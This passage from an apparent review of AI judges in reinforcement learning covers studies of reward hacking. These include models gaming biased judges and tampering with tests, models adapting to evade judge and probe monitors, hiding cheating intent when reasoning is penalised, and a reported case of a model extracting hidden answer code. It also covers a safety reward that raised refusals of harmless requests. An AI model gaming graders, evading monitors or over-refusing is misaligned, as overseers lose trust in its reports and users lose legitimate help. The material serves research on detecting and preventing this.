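| 4B model, untrained | 51.0 | 0 |
| 4B model, trained as a judge | 58.5 | 29.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49.7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.4 | 0 |

On new tasks, the trained judge's automatic verdicts stayed well within the limit, with error rates below 4 per cent on the web runs and just over 1 per cent on the tool-use runs. The large models got zeros on tool use because no threshold met the limit with enough confidence, though their verdicts may still have been useful. Rescaling a judge's probabilities can't change those zeros, because the method depends only on how the judge ranks the runs.

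Much depends on the success rate. Across seven sets, the share of runs a judge could decide roughly followed

$$1.08\,(1-\pi)(2A-1) - 0.05$$

where $\pi$ is the success rate and $A$ is the probability that the untrained judge scores a random success above a random failure. For the web runs, with a success rate of 26 per cent and $A = 0.897$, this gives 58.5 per cent. With 48 per cent successes and $A = 0.798$, as in the tool-use set, it gives 28.5. Gan and colleagues fitted the formula to only seven points, so it is a rule of thumb.

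All these figures are for rejections, because the judges rarely met the limit for passing runs. The method therefore saves people from reading failed runs but does little about false passes. Gan and colleagues note that earlier studies of live websites had found the same imbalance, with language-model judges overcounting successes and fixed rules undercounting them. The shortage of automatic passes also limits the method's use as a reward, because a group whose automatic verdicts are all rejections provides no training signal for GRPO. People would still have to label the remaining runs, which is hardly practical when each stage of training has thousands of them.

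### Judging whether a run was safe

*JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (Wang and Gao, 2026) compared five judges of safety on 5,219 recorded runs from four collections. JEV, a model from TypeSafe AI, answers fixed questions with a choice and a set of probabilities, without an explanation. The other four are general language models, of which GLM-5.2 did best. Each judge rated the risk of a run from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or more counted as unsafe.

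JEV averaged an F1 score of 77.8 across the four collections, and GLM-5.2 averaged 74.1. F1 combines the share of unsafe runs a judge finds with the share of the runs it flags that are unsafe. The two judges differ more when the two kinds of error are measured separately. Each cell gives the percentage of unsafe runs the judge missed, then the percentage of safe runs it flagged.

| Collection | JEV | GLM-5.2 |
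|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 15.3 / 7.5 | 11.8 / 0.8 |
| ATBench500 | 0.8 / 12.1 | 22.7 / 2.1 |
| TraceSafe | 36.2 / 25.1 | 40.4 / 4.2 |
| MCPHunt | 30.9 / 16.6 | 68.8 / 2.1 |

GLM-5.2 rarely flags safe runs as unsafe, but it misses more than two thirds of the unsafe runs in MCPHunt, which tests whether agents let sensitive data spread from one service to another. On the same test, JEV misses fewer unsafe runs but flags many more safe ones. Some of this difference may come from GLM-5.2's instructions, which had additional rules about evidence in the agent's favour. A lower cut-off for GLM-5.2 might also have brought the two judges' results closer.

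In MCPHunt, 22 per cent of the runs are unsafe. Serious violations will often be rarer in training, so a larger share of the flagged runs would be safe. If 20 of 1,000 runs were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, JEV would catch 14 of them and wrongly flag 163 safe runs. GLM-5.2 would catch 6 and wrongly flag 20 safe runs. A veto like the one Song and colleagues used would mostly penalize safe runs if it relied on JEV, and would miss 14 of the 20 unsafe runs if it relied on GLM-5.2.

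Some judges fail to return a valid verdict more often on unsafe runs than on safe ones. On ATBench500, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave a valid verdict for 54 per cent of the safe runs and only 6 per cent of the unsafe ones. Its accuracy of 98.7 per cent on that set was therefore calculated from 151 of the 500 runs, only 16 of them unsafe. The gap was smaller for GLM-5.2, which gave valid verdicts for 95 per cent of safe runs and 72 per cent of unsafe ones. A trainer who left runs without a verdict out of the update would exclude a larger share of the unsafe runs, which would then go unpenalised. Quinn and colleagues treat a missing verdict as a fail, which is the safer choice here.

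The labels are another reason for some caution. Wang and Gao revised them for TraceSafe and MCPHunt, which make up 80 per cent of the runs, so that a run counts as safe if the agent met an attack and resisted it. The distinction is sensible, but they leave an independent review of the labels to future work. JEV's lead depends partly on these revisions. On runs that both judges scored, its F1 is higher than the other judge's by 14 points on MCPHunt and 9 on ATBench500, but lower by 5 on R-Judge and 7 on TraceSafe.

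Both judges scored lower on runs of more than 16 steps than on runs of 5 to 8 steps. But nearly all the long runs come from MCPHunt, so it is hard to tell whether their length or the kind of task made them difficult.

JEV took about a second per run, compared with 33 seconds for GLM-5.2. At the estimated prices, a million verdicts would cost about $195 with JEV and $14,900 with GLM-5.2, and that difference may determine which judge some trainers use.

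### Looking at the environment as well as the log

A judge that reads only the log of a run can't use information the log leaves out. In one of Gan and colleagues' sets of runs, agents repaired code, and a hidden test suite decided whether each repair worked. The test results never appeared in the runs, and the judges did little better than chance, even after training.

A judge with tools of its own could look for such evidence. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate software through its screen, says such a judge might check things such as the web address the agent reached, changes to the page, or a confirmed database transaction. In the run with the failed payment, a judge that looked for a reservation would have found none, even though the agent had reported success.

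Such a judge must inspect the environment without changing it. Quinn and colleagues point out that nobody should issue a refund or place an order in a live system just to grade an agent. The judge must also inspect the records before another run changes them, so the trainer needs to keep a separate copy of the environment for each run.

Inspecting the environment mainly helps a judge check the end state of a run. A judge that inspected only the files on the shared drive would not detect that an agent had opened the restricted Norvane contract. It would need the drive's access records or the log of the run. Hu and colleagues also caution that evidence from the environment may be incomplete or open to manipulation. An agent that can write to a database might create the record that the judge checks for.

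### When the judged model is still learning

For GRPO, a judge has to tell attempts at the same task apart, but it can be accurate over many tasks without doing so. In two of Gan and colleagues' web sets, attempts at the same task mostly succeeded or failed together, with a correlation of about 0.8. A judge could be accurate on those sets just by recognising hard tasks, while giving every attempt at a task the same score. Plan-RewardBench avoids this problem because both runs in a pair attempt the same task.

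A more serious limitation is that all these tests use fixed runs, whereas a model in training changes its behaviour in response to the verdicts. Suppose that in nine out of ten failed runs, the agent's report makes the failure plain, and the judge from the first example passes 10 per cent of these. In the remaining failed runs, the agent claims success convincingly, and the judge passes 60 per cent. The average false-pass rate is 15 per cent, the same as in the first example.

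An agent in training gets more reward if it claims success after every failure, so eventually all its failures may be convincing ones. The false-pass rate would then be 60 per cent, although the judge hasn't changed. If the agent still succeeds on 20 per cent of its tasks, 73 per cent of the runs the judge passes would be failures. Gan and colleagues' thresholds could fail in the same way, because they are set on runs from before the agent's behaviour changed.

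The agent also has less reason to do the work, because a real success now raises the chance of a pass only from 60 to 90 per cent. If the agent has a 20 per cent chance of success, attempting the task instead of claiming to have done it adds 0.06 to the expected reward. A penalty of 0.1 on a single tool call would outweigh this gain.

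## Experiments on what happens when a model is trained against its judge

A judge would become less reliable if training led the agent to claim success after every failure. Several groups have tested whether this happens by training a model on a judge's scores and measuring the quality of its answers by a second method.

### Why training raises the easiest part of a score

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split a judge's score for an answer $y$ to a request $x$ into three parts:

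$$J(x,y) = r(x,y) + B(y) + \varepsilon$$

Here $r$ is the answer's true quality, $B$ is what the judge's biases add, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. They define reward hacking as the average $B$ rising during training while the average $r$ stays level or falls.

A simplified model of training explains how this can happen. Suppose each update makes an answer more probable in proportion to how far its score lies above the average. The average of any quantity then changes in proportion to its covariance with the score, which measures how closely the two rise and fall together across the model's answers. If the noise is independent of both quality and bias, this gives

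$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[r] \propto \operatorname{Var}(r) + \operatorname{Cov}(r,B), \qquad \Delta\,\mathbb{E}[B] \propto \operatorname{Var}(B) + \operatorname{Cov}(r,B)$$

So the part of the score that varies more among the model's current answers rises faster. Suppose a judge awards 1 for the right contract date and wrongly adds 0.5 if the answer vouches for its own accuracy. The agent does this in half of its answers, whether or not the date is right. If it finds the date half the time, the variance is 0.25 for quality and 0.0625 for bias, so quality rises four times as fast. If it finds the date only 5 per cent of the time, the variance of quality is 0.0475 and the bias rises faster. Quality falls if its covariance with the bias is negative and larger in size than its own variance, for example because self-praise crowds out useful content.

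The judge's score rises in all these cases, so the score alone isn't enough to distinguish real improvement from the effect of the judge's bias. A second measure can help separate them if the trainer doesn't use it as a reward and it doesn't share the judge's bias. If the second measure stops improving while the judge's score keeps rising, the extra score probably comes from bias.

### A judge with a known bias

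Wang and colleagues built a judge whose bias they controlled. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction-following tasks and health questions. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B scored each answer against a rubric, and another added 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature. The feature was certain words, a tone of well-wishing, self-praise or a fixed layout. The sum was the reward, and the rubric score alone served as the second measure.

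Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. The exceptions were the tone bias on instruction following and the layout bias on health questions, perhaps because the model rarely produced those features there. Wang and colleagues dated the start of hacking to the first step at which the average bonus was large and the feature was common among the highest-scoring answers. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds for "large" and "common" and used the most frequent result.

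| Task | Rewarded feature | Hacking starts (step) | Odds ratio | Test score after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Layout | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| Health | Tone | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| Health | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |

The test scores are from IFBench for the instruction tasks and HealthBench for the health questions. The untrained model scored 31.7 per cent on IFBench and 42.8 per cent on HealthBench. Unbiased training, which used the rubric score alone, raised these scores to 33.3 and 47.4 per cent. All six biased runs scored lower than unbiased training, and four scored lower than the untrained model.

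The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in good and in poor answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers. Hacking tended to start earlier in runs with a higher ratio. This fits the covariance term in the simplified model, because when good answers are more likely to have the feature, training on quality also makes the feature more common. With six runs, however, it is hard to rule out the simpler explanation that the model used some of these features more often from the start.

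The rubric score is an imperfect measure of quality because it comes from the same language model and includes that model's biases. Arena-Hard, an outside test in which a language model compares pairs of answers, illustrates the risk. Training the model to praise itself on instruction tasks made it worse at following instructions, but it scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, while the model trained without the bias scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that self-praise leads the grading model to give higher scores.

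### Finding the start of hacking in a training log

Most trainers have no unbiased score to compare with, so Wang and colleagues also built a language-model agent that detects shortcuts without one. The agent reads the log of a finished run, including the prompts, answers, rubrics and training scores. It compares early answers with late ones, guesses what the shortcut is, counts how often it occurs and narrows down the step at which it spread.

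In five of the six runs with hacking, the detector's estimate of when the hacking started was within 16 steps of the reference date. In the run with the layout bias, the estimate was 82 steps late, but the change was gradual, and the start could fall anywhere between steps 301 and 443 depending on the threshold. The detector's errors totaled 120 steps over the six runs, compared with 198 to 420 for Claude Code, a general coding agent, depending on the model behind it. Simpler monitors that looked at three answers from each of 16 steps, one step at a time, missed the hacking in three runs.

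All of these runs contained hacking, so the comparison doesn't measure false alarms. The detector also had the whole log, including answers from long after the hacking began. A trainer who wants to stop a run in time has only the early part of the log, where the shortcut is still rare.

### A small judge on school mathematics

A judge can go wrong in the same way even when no bias has been added to it. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, was given the correct answer and rated each solution from 1 to 5. During training of the 0.5B model, the judge's scores rose sharply, but the model's accuracy on test problems peaked early. The model had learned to fill its solutions with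 meaningless formatting that confused the judge.

The researchers tried two safeguards. The familiar one is the KL penalty for drifting from the starting model. Their own method, gradient regularisation, penalises steepness in the reward, so that training maximises

$$J(\theta) - \gamma\,\lVert \nabla_\theta J(\theta) \rVert^2$$

where $J$ is the expected reward, $\nabla_\theta J$ is its gradient with respect to the model's weights $\theta$, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The idea is that a hack often sits on a narrow peak, where a small change to the answer changes the judge's score a great deal, while a good solution stays good if the model words it slightly differently. To estimate the penalty's effect, the trainer computes the gradient, moves the weights a little way along it and computes the gradient again.

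| Reward | Safeguard | Accuracy, 0.5B model (%) | Accuracy, 1.5B model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| Judge | None | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| Judge | KL penalty | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Judge | Gradient regularisation | 41.0 | 67.8 |
| Programmatic check | None | 52.1 | 72.9 |
| Programmatic check | KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 |
| Programmatic check | Gradient regularisation | 56.2 | 75.7 |

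Without a safeguard, training on the judge's reward destroyed the 1.5B model's ability to solve the problems. The KL penalty prevented this, but it added only 3.5 points of accuracy for the 0.5B model. Gradient regularisation worked much better with both models. It also added 3 to 4 points when the reward came from a programmatic check, so a small part of its gain may have nothing to do with the judge. Even with the best safeguard, the judge's reward gave lower accuracy than the plain programmatic check, so there is little reason to use this judge when such a check is available. The figures for the 0.5B model are averages of three runs, and those for the 1.5B model come from single runs.

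In related experiments on harder mathematics, the method made each training step only about 1 per cent slower. It lengthened the weight update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

The theory behind the method is less secure than the results. Ackermann and colleagues prove a link between flat rewards and accurate ones, but the proof assumes that actions vary continuously and that similar actions have similar true quality. The second assumption can fail in arithmetic, where changing one digit can make a right answer wrong. They also acknowledge that a judge may be wrong over a broad, flat region, where the method could even encourage hacking. A judge that is lenient towards any confident answer might be an example.

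### Predicting which weakness a model will find

It would be better to know a judge's dangerous weaknesses before training starts. Listing every wrong answer that a judge accepts doesn't identify them, because a model can only learn from answers it actually produces. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore multiply the two rates. If the starting model produces a certain kind of worthless answer with probability $p$, and the judge accepts it with probability $f$, then a training step with $N$ answers will reward it about

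$$E = N\,p\,f$$

times. They call this the exposure. With 256 answers per step, a kind of answer that makes up 4 per cent of the output and passes 30 per cent of the time has an exposure of 3.1. One that makes up 1 per cent and passes 90 per cent of the time has an exposure of 2.3, so the model should exploit the first kind earlier, although the judge is much better at catching it.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems, using the verdicts of seven judges as rewards. They tracked 14 known kinds of worthless answer, such as meaningless symbols or bare claims of correctness. The model almost never produced these on its own (19 times in 174,760 answers), so the researchers first fine-tuned it on examples that contained such answers in varying amounts.

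Hacking occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the kind of answer with the highest exposure came first. The judge's false-pass rate alone picked the right one in 6 runs, and the model's own tendency alone picked it in 2. In ten further runs, Lyu and colleagues recorded their predictions in advance. They were right in three of the four runs in which a rule blocked one kind of answer, and in all six runs in which they had planted only two kinds. (Guessing would get all six right once in 64 tries.)

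A judge's overall accuracy did not predict whether the model would learn to exploit it. On ordinary answers, one judge was 97.9 per cent accurate and another 93.3 per cent. Yet in training on hard problems, the model learned to exploit the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one of three.

All the hacking took place on hard problems. If a judge accepts a share $q$ of the answers in a group of eight, each accepted answer has an advantage of $\sqrt{7(1-q)/(8q)}$. At the start, vulnerable judges accepted about 20 per cent of answers to hard problems and 64 per cent of answers to easy ones, which gives advantages of about 1.9 and 0.7. Training therefore reinforces a wrongly accepted answer much more strongly when honest successes are rare.

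Lyu and colleagues found a slightly better predictor of whether the model would exploit a weakness at all:

$$\frac{p\,(f-q)}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

This is the covariance from the simplified model, applied to a judge that gives only yes-or-no verdicts. A worthless answer becomes more common only if the judge accepts it more often than the average answer. This explains the one wrong prediction, where the judge accepted the expected kind of answer 30 per cent of the time, only slightly more than the 26 per cent of all answers it already accepted.

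Exposure predicts only which weakness the model exploits first. In several runs, another kind of worthless answer with a higher false-pass rate later took over. When the researchers blocked the answer that had come first in an earlier run, hacking started only 10 or 20 steps later with a different one, so a trainer who repairs the top-ranked weakness may gain very little time. The method also ranks only weaknesses that are already listed. Because planted examples made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data in most runs, the results don't show how often such hacking would arise by itself. It did not arise in the three comparison runs without planted examples.

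### Adding a monitor during training

If a model has started to hack its reward, a trainer can use a second system, called a monitor, to detect the hack and lower the reward. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-4B, with ten training runs per setting. In the main task, which was programming, the model could earn full reward by tampering with the tests that graded its code. The two monitors were a judge (Qwen3-235B) and a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations).

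With a simple penalty from either monitor, the judge or the probe, most runs still ended in hacking. The model adapted to both monitors. Its cheating solutions more often included explanations that made them look innocent, and 29 per cent had a block of explanation after the code, compared with 5 per cent without a monitor. Such traits correlated only weakly with the judge's mistakes, so they account for only a small part of those mistakes. The probe first missed hacks of a kind it had never detected well, and later the model's activations also shifted in ways that lowered the probe's readings.

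For comparison, the researchers simulated monitors that gave the correct verdict except in a random 10, 30 or 50 per cent of cases. The simulated monitors with 10 and 30 per cent errors did at least as well as the real ones, even where the real ones had been more accurate before training. A model can learn to produce more of the cases that a real monitor reliably gets wrong, but random errors have no pattern for it to exploit.

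How many random errors training can tolerate depends on how often honest work succeeds. A cheating solution earned 3.5, and an honest one earned 3.5 if it solved the problem and 0.5 if it merely ran. Suppose the penalty is 3, the model solves a share $s$ of problems honestly, and the monitor is wrong with probability $e$ on either kind of solution. Cheating then brings $0.5 + 3e$ on average and honest work $0.5 + 3s - 3e$, so honest work pays better if

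$$e < \frac{s}{2}$$

When hacking began, the model was solving about 35 per cent of problems, which puts the limit at an error rate of 17.5 per cent. Wong and colleagues make the same calculation for an error rate of 10 per cent and get an average reward of 0.8 for cheating and 1.25 for honest work. The monitor with a 30 per cent error rate is well beyond the limit but still matched the real monitors, which is a poor result for the real monitors.

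Easier problems raise $s$ and with it the tolerable error rate. They also reduced hacking when there was no monitor. Every unmonitored run on the hardest problem set ended in hacking, compared with 60 per cent of runs on the easiest set, where hacking also started about 70 steps later. This agrees with Lyu and colleagues' finding that false passes matter most when honest successes are rare.

Small or rare penalties didn't stop the hacking. Stronger ones stopped it more often, but they also shifted the model's activations further from what the probe could read. When the penalty had double weight and grew with the monitor's score, the model ended up giving only wrong answers in 40 per cent of runs. Dropping flagged solutions from the update, instead of penalising them, prevented the shift in activations, but the model still found hacks that the probe missed. With the judge, dropping solutions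 had no benefit.

Training worked better with a more capable judge. Four judges did about equally well on a fixed test before training, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy as the model adapted. Final performance on the programming task was 19.4 per cent with GLM 5.1 as the judge and 12.7 per cent with Qwen3-235B. A panel of judges may offer less protection than expected, because solutions that fooled Qwen3-235B also fooled the other three judges, which had played no part in training. Qwen3-235B's accuracy fell by 43 per cent, and that of the other three fell by 30 to 34 per cent.

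Wong and colleagues then combined these lessons on two other tasks. They used easier problems and a monitor that flagged more answers, which was either a stronger judge or a probe whose flagged answers they dropped. On medical questions, where the model could gain reward by agreeing with a patient's mistaken guess, hacking fell by 22 to 23 percentage points with either monitor, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. Performance dropped by 1.2 points with the probe and not at all with the judge. On short biographies, where invented details raised the reward, the judge cut hacking by 86 points but the probe by only 9. Flagging more answers causes more false alarms, and someone must know the hack well enough to tell whether the monitor catches it. They conclude that no method removed hacking without some loss of performance, though the judge came close on medical questions.

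### A probability instead of a verdict

The form of the judge's output can also make a difference. JEV, the judge that gives probabilities without explanations, can supply a reward of $1 - p$, where $p$ is its probability that an answer is harmful, or a reward of 1 if $p$ is below one half and 0 otherwise. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with two training runs for each.

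The main concern was harmful answers that JEV passes with at least 93 per cent confidence. Another safety model, Qwen3Guard, served as the second measure, and its labels determined which answers counted as harmful. The table also includes a version that adds a score for helpfulness on harmless requests. Where a cell has two values, each comes from one of the two runs.

| Measure (%) | Untrained | Probability | Yes or no | Probability and helpfulness |
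|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently passed harm, first 50 steps | – | 1.5 / 1.7 | 2.4 / 2.0 | 1.3 / 1.4 |
| Confidently passed harm, second half of training | – | 0.5 / 1.3 | 3.9 / 3.7 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| HarmBench: successful attacks | 28.7 | 4.0 / 15.3 | 16.3 / 16.7 | 1.7 / 3.3 |
| Harmless but alarming requests refused | 28.7 | 25.6 / 15.7 | 9.0 / 24.0 | 42.8 / 22.9 |
| Answers preferred to the untrained model's | 50 | 22.7 / 34.1 | 27.5 / 33.9 | 59.4 / 53.2 |

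When the reward was a yes-or-no verdict, the rate of successful attacks fell during training, but the harm that JEV overlooked grew. Both fell when the reward was a probability. One reason may be that, with the yes-or-no reward, 92 per cent of the GRPO groups for harmful requests had eight identical rewards, which gave the model nothing to learn from. With the probability, 70 to 75 per cent did. A probability can distinguish between two answers that both pass, but GRPO magnifies small differences, so the method depends on those differences being meaningful.

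The probability reward alone made answers much less helpful, and adding the helpfulness score fixed this on Llama. On Qwen2.5-7B, the probability reward cut successful attacks from 24 per cent to about 5 per cent, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 18 per cent to 48 and 77 per cent. With the helpfulness score added, refusals were 70 and 27 per cent, and the untrained model's answers were still slightly more popular than the trained model's.

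The evidence suggests, but doesn't establish, that the yes-or-no reward shifts harm to where JEV can't detect it. Another reference model, gpt-oss-120b, also found more overlooked harm in both runs. But Qwen3Guard's increase was significant only for health questions, where gpt-oss-120b found no significant change. Two people checked answers from runs with the probability reward. Of the checked answers that JEV had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged, only 13 per cent had a final label of harmful, and the two people often disagreed. Lee and colleagues didn't have people check answers from the yes-or-no runs.

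Using a judge's probability as the reward doesn't make every judge safe either. In two runs that used the probability from WildGuard, an open safety classifier, the harm WildGuard overlooked rose in both and doubled in one when measured with gpt-oss-120b. It barely changed when measured with Qwen3Guard, so a check with Qwen3Guard alone would have missed the problem. Most of the overlooked answers mixed a refusal with the forbidden content.

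Passing JEV's uncertain cases to a second judge didn't help either, because JEV's confident mistakes never reached that judge. When Lee and colleagues showed GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 the ten answers that JEV had confidently passed but people had labelled harmful, each model still caught at most one.

### Capping the judge's score with code

*A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentTune, a library for training agents that uses programmatic rules to limit the judge's scores. If an answer shares no vocabulary with the documents the agent retrieved, the code caps the judge's score at 0.2, so that a persuasive fabrication can't earn a high reward. The library can also limit the score of an agent that retrieves too much, and it can randomly vary the judge's instructions so that the policy doesn't adapt to one wording.

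The published case study reports that training an agent to search legal contracts raised its accuracy from 60 to 69 per cent. This result compares the agent with and without training, so it doesn't measure what the cap contributes. Lyngkhoi and colleagues recommend using the judge mainly for evaluation reports, since calling it for every run would slow training considerably.

The vocabulary test can penalize correct answers and miss invented ones. If the Norvane summary says only that the contract starts on 1 March 2025 and lasts 24 months, the correct answer, "28 February 2027", shares no word with it and scores at most 0.2. An invented clause about the contract would probably repeat a few words from the summary and escape the cap. A check on facts the agent can't rewrite, such as the path of each opened file, would be harder to satisfy by wording alone.

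A cap also doesn't remove the judge's influence below the limit, where normalisation still magnifies any differences between scores.

### From single answers to long agent runs

The training experiments in this section score single answers, without a series of tool calls. The covariance argument doesn't depend on the length of a run, so training should also push a model toward what the judge's bias favors when the judge scores whole runs. Some results for agents suggest this. In *SafeSearch*, for instance, the training judge and an outside judge disagreed more about the trained agent than about the agent trained on answers alone.

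Longer runs could make hacking more likely because they give the model more chances to find a weakness in the judge. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, the unprepared model rarely produced worthless answers. Even a judge that accepted them all would have rewarded only 0.03 per training step, while hacking set in at about 1.9. If an agent had the same small chance of producing one at each of 50 steps in a run, and one were enough for the judge to reward the run, the judge would reward 1.4 such runs per training step. Agent tasks also tend to be hard, and both Lyu and colleagues and Wong and colleagues saw the most hacking on hard tasks.

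On the other hand, a long run leaves more evidence that the agent didn't write, such as tool results and access records, which can contradict a false claim. The details of the remedies are less likely to carry over to long runs. For example, the tolerable error rate for a monitor depends on the rewards for cheating and for honest work, and a monitor that reads 50 steps will make different mistakes from one that reads a single program.

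A second measure also takes more work when a person needs several minutes to read each run. Checking a small sample at intervals takes less time, but it detects only large gaps. With 100 runs per check and a success rate near 50 per cent, the standard error is 5 points, so the judge's pass rate would have to differ from the true success rate by about 10 points before the gap could be distinguished from chance.

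## What developers report from their own training and testing

In June 2026 the independent evaluator METR (2026) published three very different estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, all based on the same runs. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than with any public model it had tested on the same agent software, so the estimate depended on how it scored those runs. The last column of the table gives the closest equivalent in training.

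| Detected cheating counts as | Time horizon (hours) | 95% interval | Equivalent in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 | 5 to 40 | A gate on the reward |
| Nothing (run discarded) | 71 | 13 to 11,400 | Leaving flagged runs out of the update |
| Success | Over 270 | – | Answer-only reward |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Its standard method counts cheating as failure, which may understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had found no shortcut. Undetected cheating counts as success, which inflates the estimate. Discarding the cheating runs leaves no data for several of the long tasks, which is why that estimate is so uncertain.

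The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, and the only difference is how the scorer judges the steps. For this evaluation, METR also had access to the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. Researchers disagree about whether a judge whose verdict is used as a reward should read that text.

### What a judge gains and loses by reading the reasoning

Suppose the contract agent opens the restricted file. It may have misread the folder's name, or it may have reasoned that nobody would check. The tool calls are the same in both cases, so a judge that reads only the calls can't tell a mistake from a deliberate violation. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by a broad group of AI researchers, notes that a model's written reasoning may contain things its outputs "are explicitly rewarded against displaying, such as intent to misbehave".

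The argument against starts from the same observation. The reasoning is informative because the model hasn't been rewarded for making it look better. If a judge penalises violations it finds in the reasoning, training will favour runs that don't mention them. For example, suppose a judge scores four runs of the contract agent, recognises the violation only when the agent admits it, and then subtracts 1.

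| Run | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Right date, restricted file, reasoning admits breaking the rule | 0 | −1 |
| Right date, restricted file, no admission | 1 | +1 |
| Right date, permitted file | 1 | +1 |
| Wrong date, permitted file | 0 | −1 |

Training discourages the admission but not opening the restricted file, because the advantages of the two runs that open it cancel out. If code checks the file path instead, both runs get a reward of 0 and an advantage of −0.58, and the agent gains nothing by leaving out the admission. Penalising the reasoning therefore does most harm when nothing else in the run reveals the violation, which is also when a judge most needs to read the reasoning.

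In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained an agent on programming tasks and reduced its reward when a language model reading its reasoning found an intention to cheat. Mild pressure of this kind improved the agent, but under stronger pressure it still cheated at a significant rate and hid its intention. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* concludes that reading a model's goals from its reasoning works only if training puts no pressure on that reasoning.

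Many judges in the published experiments read the agent's reasoning, including the one that compared whole runs for Agarwal and colleagues. Loye and colleagues' deduction for empty reasoning is milder, because it depends only on whether the agent wrote any.

### Separating the grader from the monitor

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for the reinforcement learning of frontier models. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, one of them is that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. Developers should instead tune the graders to penalise attempts to exploit the training environment. The practice predates the guidelines, since METR credited OpenAI in June with not training against the chain of thought.

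OpenAI also wants developers to be able to trace every later use of a model that turns out to be misaligned, including grading, according to the Chinese news site IT之家 in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. A frozen judge may have supplied rewards for several newer models before anyone discovers a fault in it, and a developer can't undo the damage without knowing which models those were.

A different system still reads the model's reasoning during training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect the model's internal activations at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which read the tool calls, the available reasoning and the full sequence of events. If a serious violation looks likely, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it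 was a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the system adds 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it monitors.

In this arrangement, the model's reasoning can cause a run to be stopped but can't lower its reward, whereas the monitors that Wong and colleagues tested fed directly into training. This separation is useful but incomplete, because if staff respond to alerts by changing the training tasks or discarding a version of the model, they end up keeping models that cause fewer alerts. A few such decisions influence the model far less than a penalty on every run, but they push it in the same direction. METR warns that continued training could make models better at evading the monitors, and says it might worry more if future models showed far fewer faults.

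Hiding the reasoning from the grader doesn't fully protect it either. When GRPO uses a single reward per run, a penalty for opening the restricted file also makes the reasoning before that call less likely. But a grader that can't see the reasoning does at least penalise opening the file equally, whether or not the reasoning mentions it.

### Graders that saw the reasoning by mistake

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed that graders had access to reasoning in training runs. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects Anthropic's cases, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses OpenAI's. (CoT stands for chain of thought.)

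| Model | Share of training runs exposed | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | – | Unclear priorities about whether to avoid it |
| Claude Opus 4.6, earlier error | Below 0.01%, mostly near the end of training | Technical error |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview | About 8% | Technical error that went unnoticed across models |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | Some graders received the reasoning |

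The 8 per cent came from three kinds of training environment: using software through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The first two are typical agent work.

These shares count the runs in which a grader could read the reasoning. They don't show how often the reasoning changed a score.

Redwood Research suggests that inspecting 100 random examples of what the graders received could have caught the larger error in a few hours. That seems right, because if 8 per cent of the inputs contain reasoning, the chance that none of 100 does is $0.92^{100}$, or about 0.02 per cent. The same inspection would have had at most a 1 per cent chance of catching the earlier error. An automated test can cover more runs. It changes only the reasoning in a finished run, grades the run again and checks whether the score moves by more than the judge's ordinary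 variation. OpenAI found its own lapse after building a system that scans training runs for this kind of exposure.

OpenAI concluded that the exposure had probably done little harm. It found no measurable difference in the rewards when graders could see the reasoning, and its measure of how well a monitor can predict misbehaviour stayed about constant over the affected training. It also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found the measure unaffected, but it didn't retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

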